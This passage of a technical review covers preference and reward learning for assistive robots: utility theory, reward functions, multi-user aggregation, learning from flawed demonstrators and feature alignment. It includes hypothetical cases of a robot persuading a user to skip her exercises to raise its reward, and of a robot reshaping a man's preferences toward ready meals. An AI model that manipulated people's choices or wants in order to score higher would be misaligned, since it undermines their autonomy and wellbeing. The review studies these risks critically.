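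Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, draw on anthropology to argue that values take their meaning from particular situations and cultures and change with them. The same review of 94 papers found that most used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, 91% did not say whose values they meant, and 53% treated values as static. The papers came from a search for work citing four influential publications, mostly about training language models on human feedback, a technique that maximises a learned reward. The 87% is therefore largely a result of the search, and Smart and colleagues themselves call it unsurprising. The 53% is shaky because pairs of annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time. The paper reports average agreement of about 85%, but the 15 figures in its table average 70%.

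The review is better evidence that researchers neglect the question than that utility functions are the wrong answer. Smart and colleagues also say utility theory treats people as entirely self-interested. The four axioms don't imply this, since a man who cares more about his wife's comfort than his own can satisfy all of them.

If preferences are neither basic nor stable, a robot needs some other standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the norms of its role. In their view, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, respects the values behind their requests, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. So if the woman can't choose between company and calm, the robot explains the difference and lets her decide each time. It still has to learn her preferences, such as how she takes her coffee. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society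 should decide collectively what the norms are.

### What a reward function can still do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks. People who are buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, so a single score can represent what they want there. Problems arise when a robot adds up scores across tasks. Suppose it earns 10 points an hour for serving drinks and 4 for helping its user with her walking exercises, which often go badly. If it maximises the total and can talk, it has an incentive to persuade her not to exercise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such a system should compare two courses of events only if the user gives the same instructions at the same times in both. It would then do each task as well as it could, without preferring one task to another. They admit that nobody knows how to build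 this at scale.

Another reply is that a robot can cope with vague preferences by staying uncertain about the reward function. This works well for the weight on a laptop, where the person has a view but has never expressed it as a number. It works less well for a gap, where the person has no preference. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that the woman prefers the talkative robot by one point or that she prefers the silent one by the same amount. It asks her, and she picks the talkative one because she has to pick something. With β = 3, the robot now assigns a 95% probability to a preference she doesn't have. If her answers alternate instead, its estimate of the difference stays near zero, and a small saving in battery power could determine how it behaves.

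Other representations can leave the two robots unranked. One gives each option a range instead of a single score, say 0 to 2 for the talkative robot and 0.5 to 1.5 for the silent one. The ranges overlap, so the robot leaves the choice to her, and they still overlap after the biscuit raises the first range to between 0.5 and 2.5. A *conditional preference network* uses no numbers. It records that she prefers speed if the robot talks and slowness if it is silent, and that she prefers talk if it is fast and silence if it is slow. These preferences rank her two acceptable robots above the other two, but not against each other.

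However, richer models are harder to fit. A utility function that can score whole histories in any way can explain any behaviour by rewarding only that behaviour, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Richer models are also harder to check, because a user can read through ten weights but not 1,024.

A simple reward function can also harm a person by leaving out things they value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose fixed objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can always score higher by taking resources from the attributes its objective omits. If these attributes can fall far enough, the person eventually ends up worse off than before the robot started, with no limit to the loss. The person can instead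 end up better off by updating the objective at intervals. The model assumes that the person has a complete utility function, so it addresses attributes missing from the robot's objective rather than gaps in how the person ranks outcomes.

A robot that only carries cups faces the problems of interacting features, past events and omitted attributes. Better features can solve these problems, and regular correction by the user limits the damage from anything still missing. Preferential gaps seldom matter for this robot, because a user who can't rank two routes across the table will usually accept either. The gaps do matter when a robot has to decide whether to bring its user coffee or encourage her to get up and fetch it, because comfort, safety and independence conflict and she may have no fixed way of trading them off. For that decision, the norms of a good assistant are much more useful than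 a more precise estimate of her reward function.

### When the robot changes what its user wants

A robot can also change a person's preferences. Suppose a man values cooking with a robot's help at 6 points a month and having it bring him ready meals at 5. If it brings his meals for a month, he gets out of practice at cooking and comes to value ready meals at 8. Over a year, helping him cook gives him 12 × 6 = 72 points, and bringing meals gives him 5 + 11 × 8 = 93. A robot that maximises his satisfaction over the year will therefore stop helping him cook, even though he prefers cooking today, and by the end of the year he will say he is happy with the ready meals.

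*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a standard based on satisfying expressed preferences doesn't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. Scoring the whole year by the man's present preferences would solve this case, because bringing meals would score only 60. But under the same rule, the robot would keep him at the stove even after he had decided for himself to spend his evenings painting.

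Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish several causes of preference change. When people learn something new, a robot can aim at what they would want if they were better informed. That approach doesn't help when preferences drift, when people deliberately take up a new way of life, or when they stop wanting what they can't have. For example, a user whose feeding robot never lets her choose the next bite may stop wanting to choose. There is no agreed test for which of these changes a robot may bring about.

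A physical robot may influence people more than software on a screen does. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of autonomy and manipulation among the main risks of robots that adapt to individuals. It cites a review of 65 studies in which physical presence improved people's perceptions of an agent, and healthcare research in which people followed a robot's instructions more than a tablet's. Other studies it cites found no difference in trust between a robot and a virtual character. These results concern perceptions, trust and compliance, so they don't show that robots change what people want over months of use.

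Andriella and colleagues also separate *customisation*, in which the user chooses the settings, from changes the robot makes on its own. Customisation is more transparent, but it takes effort and disadvantages people who lack time, confidence or technical skill. The robot could learn harmless details, such as how high to carry a cup, while the user decides how much she does for herself.

### When people in a household disagree

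Even a robot that only carries cups may have to serve people with different preferences. The laptop on the table may belong to the coffee drinker's daughter, who is at work and can't push the robot's arm away from it.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a robot and everyone in a household satisfy the four axioms and share the same beliefs, and the robot prefers whatever they all prefer, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, though Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. If a carer values a camera in the bathroom at 2 points, a daughter values it at 3, and the woman who uses the bathroom values it at −4, then equal weights give a total of 1 and the camera goes in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss other rules for AI systems, such as a veto for the people affected or full weight for the strongest objection,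 either of which would keep the camera out.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot weigh people's reasons instead of their utilities. In their case study, a robot takes an older person through balance and walking tests, and a test goes wrong. The carer wants to repeat it and the older person doesn't. Each reason starts with a *base score* between 0 and 1, as does each of the two options, and can support or attack an option or another reason. If E is the total strength of an item's supporters minus that of its attackers, and b is its base score, then

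strength = b + (1 − b) · E² / (1 + E²) if E is above 0

strength = b − b · E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

All base scores are 0.5. The carer gives two reasons for repeating the test: the robot sometimes measures wrongly, and people deserve a second chance. The older person gives one reason against it, lack of time. For repeating, E = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Reasons for repeating count against not repeating, and vice versa, so not repeating has a strength of 0.4 and the robot decides to repeat the test.

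The older person then loses their balance. This supports a further reason, the risk of a fall, and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. E for repeating is now 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strength of repeating drops to 0.495, against 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot changes its decision without any retraining.

The method makes the reasons explicit, so people can dispute them one at a time, but it still puts different values on a single scale. In this example, the robot picks the option whose supporters add up to more than its attackers. People can therefore gain influence by listing more reasons, and small changes in the scores can reverse the result. If the carer's two reasons had started at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the robot would have repeated the test despite the loss of balance.

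Civit and colleagues collected the reasons in design sessions with healthcare staff and care recipients, but they did not test the computed decisions in a trial with people affected by them. They consider giving a carer's health-related reasons higher scores because carers may know more about health, but warn that this could put the carer's preferences ahead of the older person's autonomy.

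## Learning from teachers who make mistakes and differ from one another

An assistive robot learns much of what it knows from several people with different skills and habits. Copying a clumsy demonstration will make the robot clumsy, and averaging two good ones may produce a bad result. Researchers have tried to build robots that surpass their teachers, correct the teachers' input before learning from it, separate what all the teachers want from what each one wants, or use a model of people that better predicts their mistakes.

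### Doing better than the teacher

A robot that has worked out its teacher's goal can in principle plan a better way of reaching it. In practice, the reward function that best explains a clumsy demonstration may also reward the clumsiness. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, have the robot make even worse versions of the demonstration and learn from the contrast. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

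1. The robot clones the teacher's behaviour.
2. It performs the task many times with the cloned policy, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
3. It ranks the runs by how much noise they contained, assuming that more noise makes the result worse.
4. It trains a neural network to score situations so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts this ranking.
5. It searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest score.

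If spills become more common as the noise rises, the network learns that spills are bad. Anything equally common at every noise level does not affect the score. The last step can then produce behaviour that scores higher than the demonstration, such as a steadier grip than the teacher's. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, the resulting policies could do significantly better than the demonstrator without anyone having to rank anything.

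Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which the robot is sure to beat its teacher. The teacher must fall short of the best possible performance by more than

ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, ε_Φ measures how far the robot's final behaviour is from the best behaviour, and γ is the discount factor. If ε is 0.01, the second term is 0.4 when γ is 0.95 and 2 when γ is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore easiest to meet when the teacher is poor and the robot doesn't have to look far ahead.

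Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that a ranking does not record how much noise each run contained. They prove that, given three runs, D-REX's training rule puts the middle run's score halfway between the other two, whether that run contained 50% noise or 1%. The proof assumes that the three scores can vary freely. A network that scores situations is more constrained, because it must give two almost identical runs almost the same score. But measurements in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks support the objection. Performance followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased, with an average fit (R²) of 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption.

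*Self-supervised reward regression* makes use of this curve. The robot starts with *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns to tell the teacher's behaviour from the robot's while the robot learns to fool it. This gives the robot a policy to add noise to and a rough reward function with which to score the noisy runs. It then fits the scores with

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

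where η is the share of random actions and the other four letters set the curve's height, steepness and position. Finally, it trains a new reward function so that each run's total matches the curve, and searches for the policy with the highest reward. The curve smooths out errors in the rough scores. Chen and colleagues also add noise during the adversarial stage, because a network that has seen only the robot's current behaviour scores noisier behaviour unreliably.

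They tested the method on three simulated walking and running robots. The table gives the true reward that each policy earned:

| Simulated robot | Average demonstration | D-REX | Self-supervised reward regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

The better noisy data accounted for part of the gain. For Hopper, the correlation between D-REX's learned reward and the true reward rose from −0.02 to 0.88 when D-REX used the same data as the new method. The new method reached 0.94. For Ant, D-REX reached only 0.20 on that data and the new method reached 0.97, so the curve was essential there.

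However, the researchers learned five reward functions with each method and trained the final policy on the one that best matched the true reward. Nobody could make that selection in a home, because the true reward is what the robot is trying to learn.

They also taught a real arm to hit a table-tennis ball with topspin by guiding it through five deliberately mediocre strokes. The learned stroke returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations. They also claim 40% more topspin. They measured topspin by the ball's downward acceleration, which rose by 14%, but this includes gravity, so the spin itself may have increased by more. These figures come from ten successful strokes. The policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for the adversarial method alone.

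Both methods assume that random noise makes behaviour worse in the same ways that the teacher falls short. A teacher's habit can break this assumption. Suppose a teacher always carries coffee straight over the laptop, although they would prefer it to go round. The cloned arm does the same, but random actions push it off that path, so it spends less time over the laptop in the noisier runs. Crossing the laptop then looks like good performance, and the robot may learn to seek it out.

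In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) acknowledge two related weaknesses of using random noise to degrade behaviour. The same amount of noise can do a lot of harm or very little, depending on whether it comes at a critical moment, and random actions produce only some of the ways a task can go wrong. They tried degrading the behaviour systematically instead, and obtained reward functions that matched the true reward at least as well as those of a leading method.

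When several people teach the same task, a robot can learn from the differences in their skill instead of adding noise. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict which teacher made each move. Suppose Ann takes the coffee round the laptop on 90% of her trips and Ben on 10% of his. If they make equally many trips, nine out of ten trips round the laptop are Ann's, so a network that learns to tell the teachers apart also learns something about which trips are good. The robot alternates between scoring each move and estimating each teacher's skill as the share of their moves that score above 0.5. It then uses the scores as a reward and refines them with data from its own attempts.

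The same data would fit equally well if Ben were the skilled one and going over the laptop were right. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof relied on such reversals, and Pan and colleagues resolve the ambiguity here by asking an expert about as little as one move. In simulated control tasks, they tested groups of teachers who made good moves 10% to 90% of the time, and others who did so only 5% to 15% of the time. In both cases, their method beat the alternatives and performed about as well as methods trained only on the good moves. The method assumes that all the good moves come from one ideal policy and all the bad ones from one bad policy, so it doesn't account for two skilled teachers who go round opposite sides of the laptop.

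### Correcting the teacher's habits

Another approach is to correct the teacher's input and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. In *DAgger*, a widely used algorithm, the robot attempts the task while the teacher labels each moment with what it should do. The robot adds these labels to its data and retrains. DAgger works well with an ideal teacher, but in a 2017 study by Laskey and colleagues it could do worse with human teachers than simple cloning. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay attribute this to the poor quality of human labels and the differences between people in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021). For example, some people react late, and others turn the steering wheel too far.

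Their method, MIND MELD, learns each person's habits from calibration tasks and then adjusts the labels. Thirty-four people sat at a steering wheel and watched 12 recorded drives, in which a simulated car headed for a large orange ball without always taking the best path. They turned the wheel as they thought the car should turn, while a path planner worked out the correct position at each moment. A network then learned to predict the difference between the person's label and the correct one:

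corrected label = person's label − predicted error

The wheel positions ran from −2.5 to 2.5. If someone turns to 1.5 and the network predicts that they have gone 0.6 too far, the robot learns from 0.9 instead. The network predicts this from a short stretch of the person's steering and an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes the person. Another part of the network is trained to recover the embedding from the corrections, which pushes the embedding to capture how the person steers.

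Schrum and colleagues first tried this on simulated teachers who steered too early, too late, too much or too little. The embeddings sorted the teachers by habit, and the labels improved by 61% on the calibration tasks and 55% on new ones. With real people, the labels improved by 63%, and the embeddings correlated with how people steered. These figures measure label quality, not how well a robot drives after learning from the labels. A later extension, Reciprocal MIND MELD, also uses the estimated habits to advise the teacher.

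The calibration requires a known right answer. When the task is to reach an orange ball, the answer is known because everyone has been told the goal. At the coffee table, the right answer depends on the person. If the planner leaves 20 centimetres between cup and laptop and the person steers 40 centimetres away, they may be over-correcting or nervous about the laptop. A robot calibrated on such a task would treat the nervousness as a steering error and remove it from every later correction. A designer should therefore calibrate on tasks where people's values don't change the right answer.

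MIND MELD also assumes that people's habits carry over from one task to the next. Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting study gives some reason to doubt this, since people's readiness to correct the robot arm depended on how well it had been doing.

Gombolay recommends a different remedy when people make mistakes because a problem is too large for them. The robot learns from how they handle small versions of it, using a model that doesn't depend on the problem's size, and then applies that model to the large version. He cites uses in healthcare, manufacturing and military tasks.

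### What teachers share and what is their own

Learning from each person separately avoids mixing their styles but wastes what they have in common. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, divide each teacher's reward into two parts:

reward for style *i* = task reward + αᵢ · personal reward for style *i*

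The weight αᵢ sets how much the personal part counts. The method, *multi-style reward distillation*, starts with demonstrations that someone has sorted by style. For each style, the robot learns a reward function and a policy by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. At the same time, it trains a shared task reward and penalises differences between that reward and the reward for each style. The penalty moves whatever the styles have in common into the shared reward. The robot ends up with one task reward for everyone, plus a personal reward and a policy for each style.

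Suppose the reward functions learned from Ann and Ben score the three possible routes like this, and the shared part is their average:

| Route | Ann | Ben | Shared part | Ann's personal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the laptop | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| Right of the laptop | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| Over the laptop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the shared reward, the robot goes round the laptop, and it can add the personal part for whoever is drinking the coffee. Differences between teachers are also useful evidence, because with only Ann's demonstrations, the robot couldn't tell whether going left was part of the task.

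Chen and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks and on a real robot playing table tennis. The learned task reward correlated highly with the true one, and policies trained on the personal rewards reproduced the different styles. The method assumes that every teacher does the task nearly as well as possible and puts the task ahead of personal style, so it handles differences in style better than poor demonstrations. It also can't detect a mistake that every teacher makes. If they all tilt the cup because the arm is awkward to hold, the learned task reward will favour tilting.

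Sorting demonstrations by style requires an expert, and a home robot will keep meeting new people. According to Gombolay, an extension called FLAIR does not need labelled styles and lets the robot continue learning as more people teach it. In tests where people taught a table-tennis robot different strokes, FLAIR aligned the robot with them better than separate models for each user did, both by objective measures and in the users' opinion.

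Another extension, DROID, learns only from recorded data, so the robot doesn't have to practise by trial and error. Gombolay reports that researchers used it to infer the personal values of NASA planners from the paths they designed for the Mars rover Curiosity. This was a favourable test, since the method assumes competent teachers and the planners are trained specialists. Avoiding trial and error matters more in homes, where a robot could damage things while it practises, for example by spilling coffee on a laptop.

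### Changing the model of the person

A designer can also give the robot a better account of how people choose. The most ambitious option, which Shah and colleagues attempted in a 2019 paper, is to learn people's biases from data together with their values. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) say in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that work of this kind often finds that building in known biases improves learning. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that learning biases and values together requires something besides behaviour, such as a few tasks where the robot already knows what the person wants, or an assumption that people are usually close to rational.

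A less ambitious change is to model habits. In the Boltzmann-rational model, each trip is a separate choice, so a person who made a mistake yesterday is no more likely to make it today. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the robot already knows that the person wants the shortest walk, the usual model still predicts route B on the fifth day. They apply the formula to whole policies instead:

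P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the total reward the person can expect from following it. The robot starts by considering every policy, treating better ones as more likely, and narrows them down as it watches the person. After seeing the person take route A for four days, it predicts that they will take route A again.

There are too many policies to list, so the researchers train a network that takes the current situation and a few random numbers and outputs an action. Each set of random numbers defines one policy. Training rewards the network for policies that are good and different from one another, and it needs no human data if the reward function is known. To predict a particular person, the robot looks for the set of numbers whose policy best fits what the person has done so far.

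Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model in Overcooked, a game in which two players make and deliver soup together. After less than three minutes of observed play, it predicted real players much better than the usual Boltzmann model, which did no better than guessing in some environments. It also did about as well as a model trained to imitate people using far more human data. An artificial partner that used the new model also worked better with a simulated person.

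In these tests, the robot knew the reward function. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that their model will also help robots infer unknown rewards, and a calculation for the coffee table suggests why it might. As before, the short path costs 1, the detour costs 2, crossing the laptop adds 3 for someone who minds, β is 1 and the robot starts at even odds. In the right-hand column, each person has a fixed tendency to take the short path, and the robot applies the policy formula to the average reward per trip. The table shows how sure the robot is that the person doesn't mind:

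| What the robot has seen | Each trip is a separate choice | Trips share a habit |
|---|---|---|
| One trip over the laptop | 86% | 63% |
| Three trips over the laptop | 99.6% | 73% |
| Three trips over the laptop, then one detour | 98.6% | 64% |

The arm takes the short path only when it is more than two-thirds sure, so a single detour is enough to send it around the laptop again under the habit model, whereas under the usual model it would ignore the detour. But the habit model doesn't fully protect a person who always makes the same mistake, because after three trips the arm crosses the laptop under either model.

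People may also be reliable in some situations and not in others. Someone might steer well across an open table and badly near its edge. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function of the state, β(s):

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) · R(s; θ))

The sum runs over the states along the path. The robot can observe only the effect of the product, so it can't tell from one person's behaviour whether that person is careless near the edge or doesn't mind being there. Lerner therefore combines data from several people who share the same goal but are clumsy in different places. The idea is plausible but almost untested. Apart from a check in a grid world that the method could recover values of β and θ from simulated behaviour, the planned experiments did not take place. Other researchers have given each feature its own β.

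Horter and colleagues vary β with each answer a person gives, to reduce the effect of cognitive biases on language models trained from human feedback. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the answer a person preferred reflects such a bias. The training then uses

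β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 and one with D = 0.2 gets 0.95. Three suspect answers then count for much less than one sound answer. Because D depends on the chosen answer and not on the question, someone who sees through the Linda problem still counts almost fully.

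The main test used a dataset with 29 types of bias. The researchers turned each question into a choice between a correct and a biased answer, and labelled the biased one as preferred three times out of four. After training with the varying β, the model answered 67.6% of new questions correctly, up from 42.4% before training. With a fixed β of 1, accuracy fell to about 1.8%, and lower fixed values gave similar results. When most of the labels are wrong, the model still learns the wrong preferences even if β is lowered for all of them.

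The researchers simulated all the biased feedback in this experiment. The judge supplied much of the information that the method appears to recover from people. It had to detect which answers were biased, and its judgments were adjusted using 20 labelled examples for each type of bias. For the types where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point.

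The questions also had correct answers, whereas a preference about coffee and laptops has none. A judge that dismissed an unusual preference as a bias would be overruling the person. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism and defend the method only for biases that psychologists have long studied.

### How much of the rational model remains

Most of these methods keep a modified form of the noisy-rational assumption. Self-supervised reward regression and multi-style reward distillation both start from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the exponential formula of Ziebart and colleagues. With the personal reward added, each teacher is still modelled as a noisy maximiser, but each maximises a different sum of rewards. The Boltzmann policy distribution applies the exponential formula to policies instead of paths, and Laidlaw and Dragan say it may fail for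 people who are far from optimal.

The β that varies by response always lies between 0 and 1, so a robot using it can at most ignore a biased answer. The robot therefore misses the benefit that Chan and colleagues found in learning from a bias it knows about.

MIND MELD and the method of Pan and colleagues depart further from the exponential formula. MIND MELD predicts errors directly without inferring a reward, and Pan's method treats each teacher as a mixture of good and bad moves. But both assume that there is a correct action the teacher can miss, which makes sense for steering toward a ball. None of the methods in this section would help with the woman who couldn't choose between a talkative robot and a silent one, because they all treat inconsistency as noise around a right answer.

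Keeping the rational model, however, lets a robot make useful predictions from a few minutes of behaviour, while a model that assumes nothing about people's goals has to learn everything from data. An amended rational model may be the best one available for an assistive robot that sees one person for a few trips a day.

### Realistic people as training partners

Robots also practise with simulated people before they meet real ones. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether realism makes a simulated person a better training partner. They call the possible conflict between realism and usefulness for training *objective mismatch*.

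They built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. Some followed hand-written rules, some were neural networks trained on recordings of German traffic or of people passing objects to each other, and two of the driving models accelerated and swerved at random. The researchers scored every model on standard measures of realism and variety. They then trained a robot policy with each model and tested it against all the models for that task, refitted on separate recordings. For each measure, they calculated how much worse the policy was when they picked the training partner by that measure instead of picking the best one:

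regret = (best policy's reward − chosen policy's reward) / (best policy's reward − worst policy's reward)

A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the best training partner, and 1 means that it picked the worst.

No measure was reliable across both tasks and all the ways of describing a movement. Choosing by the Fréchet distance, a common measure of how closely generated data match real data, gave the worst handover partner in all 14 settings tested. On the motorway, its regret ranged from 0 to 0.85. An averaged comparison of features such as speed and acceleration had a regret of 0 on the motorway and 1 for handovers. The handover model chosen this way was one of the two whose movements looked most human.

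Training with the same kind of driver as in the test didn't guarantee the best result either. In traffic made up of one rule-based type of driver, the policy trained with that type earned 26.9 points, and policies trained with five other types all did better. Three of those five driver types were neural networks that crashed in 45% to 63% of their own simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult drivers teach a robot to cope with trouble, as long as their behaviour still has some structure. Policies trained with the random drivers, who crashed more than 90% of the time, did poorly.

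The people in the final tests were simulated too, so the study doesn't show which training partner would best prepare a robot for real people. The overall motorway scores also average over all eight types of driver, including the two random ones, which favours robots that can cope with unrealistic traffic. The result for the single rule-based type avoids this second problem.

The study by Jiang and colleagues does not contradict the Lunar Lander experiment of Hong and colleagues, in which a more realistic human model helped. Hong's robot used the model to interpret what people did, whereas Jiang's robots used it to practise. An accurate model of a hesitant person may suit a robot that has to interpret that person's pushes on its arm, while a more erratic model may be better for teaching the arm to take a cup without dropping it. A designer who needs both may have to build two models and judge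 each by how well the robot performs its task when using it.

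## Finding out which features a person cares about

A robot can have a perfect model of how its teacher chooses and still learn the wrong values, because it can explain the teacher's behaviour only with the features it has. Suppose a cat is asleep next to the laptop, and a person who cares only about the cat carries the coffee round both. The robot has features for path length and for crossing the laptop, but none for cats. With the costs used earlier and β = 1, three such trips make the robot 97% sure that the person minds coffee over the laptop. If the cat then moves to the other end of the table, the robot may carry the coffee straight over it.

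A robot that keeps track of its uncertainty can still become more confident in a wrong reward function. Bayes' rule divides probability among only the reward functions the robot considers, so if all of them are wrong, the one that best fits the evidence still gains probability.

### What counts as the right features

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, use the word *representation* for whatever a person or robot extracts from its observations in order to carry out or judge a task. A list of features is one kind. A robot's representation should meet four requirements:

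- it captures everything about the task that matters to the person;
- it leaves out what doesn't matter, so that the robot can't mistake a coincidence for a preference;
- the robot can learn it without taking much of the person's time and effort;
- people can understand it.

*Representation alignment* is the search for the robot representation that scores highest on

alignment = − min over F of Σ ‖F · φ_R − φ_H‖² − c · (number of robot features)

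Here φ_R is the robot's list of feature values in a situation and φ_H is the person's. The sum runs over all situations, and c is the penalty for each extra feature. F converts the robot's features into the person's by taking weighted sums. More complicated conversions might fit better, but the robot would need more data to learn them, so restricting F to weighted sums represents the third requirement. The formula omits the fourth requirement. Bobu and colleagues argue that a robot that can make this conversion can also use it to explain itself.

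Suppose the person's features are whether the cup is near the laptop and whether it is near the cat, each scored 0 or 1, and consider the four possible combinations. If a robot has only the laptop feature, its best estimate of the cat feature is half the laptop feature's value, which gives a total squared error of 1.5. Alignment is the negative of this error, minus c for each feature the robot has, so it is −1.5 − c. Adding the cat feature removes the error and changes the alignment to −2c, which is an improvement if c is below 1.5. Adding the colour of the tablecloth as well lowers the alignment to −3c.

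Nobody can calculate this score for a real person, because the features that person cares about are in their head. The definition is more useful for comparing kinds of representation. Raw sensor data contain nearly everything, but a robot would need an impractical number of demonstrations to learn what matters in them. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structured representations align better but require more effort from people.

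### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot can at least detect when none of its reward functions explains what a person did. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has the robot estimate β together with θ instead of fixing β in advance. A θ that explains the behaviour well gets a high β. If even the best θ makes the person look almost random, β is low for every θ, which suggests that a feature is missing. The method considers only weight vectors of length 1, so that θ and β cannot compensate for each other.

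For a push, the robot needs a faster test. It compares the person's push, u, with the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of joint torques in a push and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's height above the table. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down with a force of 1.1 when 1 would have been enough, so the difference in the squares is 0.21. Someone protecting the cat pushes sideways with a force of 5 and happens to lower the cup by the same amount, so the difference is 24. The second estimate of β is 114 times lower. The robot then changes its weights by less the more likely it is that the push concerned something it doesn't know about. It could also ignore the push, or stop and ask.

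In one study, 12 people pushed a real robot arm to correct it when it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, it behaved significantly better if it estimated β than if β was fixed, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. But estimating β only limited the unwanted changes, and a robot with no feature for the cup's angle never learned to keep the cup upright.

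The test can also fail to detect that the robot lacks a feature. In a separate experiment, 12 people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and the robot became confident that they were avoiding the laptop. It would make the same mistake with the cat beside the laptop.

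False alarms are possible too. When the same people showed the arm how to stay close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the height along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration was to drop to the table at once, and the natural movements looked like errors. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) therefore distinguishes between a missing feature, a feature that the robot has learned badly, and a clumsy person. All three lower β, but the first calls for a new feature, the second for more data on an old one, and the third for patience.

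### Teaching a feature directly

Once the robot suspects a gap, the person can fill it with *feature traces*, which *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, develop the method as follows:

1. The estimated β of a push falls below a threshold, and the robot asks for traces.
2. The person places the cup where the feature is strongest, such as right above the cat, and moves it away until the feature no longer matters. They repeat this in other directions and from other heights.
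3. The robot treats every earlier point on a trace as having more of the feature than every later point. It trains a neural network to score positions so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts these comparisons.
4. A second part of the training pushes all the starting points toward one high score and all the end points toward one low score.
5. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original push and uses it to update the weight.

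A trace with 31 points provides 465 comparisons, so ten traces provide 4,650 without the person assigning any numerical values. But a trace only defines the feature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the robot still needs another kind of feedback to learn how much the feature matters.

An expert using a real arm could teach simple features, such as horizontal distance from a laptop, with only four traces. Twelve novices with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic prevented them from using the real one. Their features were less accurate than the expert's, but much closer to those than to random guesses. When the robot lacked just one feature, it learned a more accurate reward function with the novices' traces than a neural network did from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.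 It no longer had this advantage when all three features came from the novices.

The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so they did not test whether people can identify what bothers them about a robot's movement and then find a trace that shows it. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to trace something as abstract as comfort.

In *SIRL* (2023), people judge which of the robot's behaviours are similar instead of isolating a feature, and a network learns to give similar behaviours similar descriptions. Two paths that stay far from the laptop and hold the cup on its side should get similar descriptions, even if the arm moves quite differently in each. The robot then uses these descriptions to learn a particular person's reward function from comparisons. According to the 2024 review by Bobu and colleagues, descriptions learned this way usually aligned better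 with the true features than raw data or descriptions learned without human help, but they did badly when people had made too few judgements. The descriptions are also lists of unnamed numbers, so a user can't easily check whether the cat is represented.

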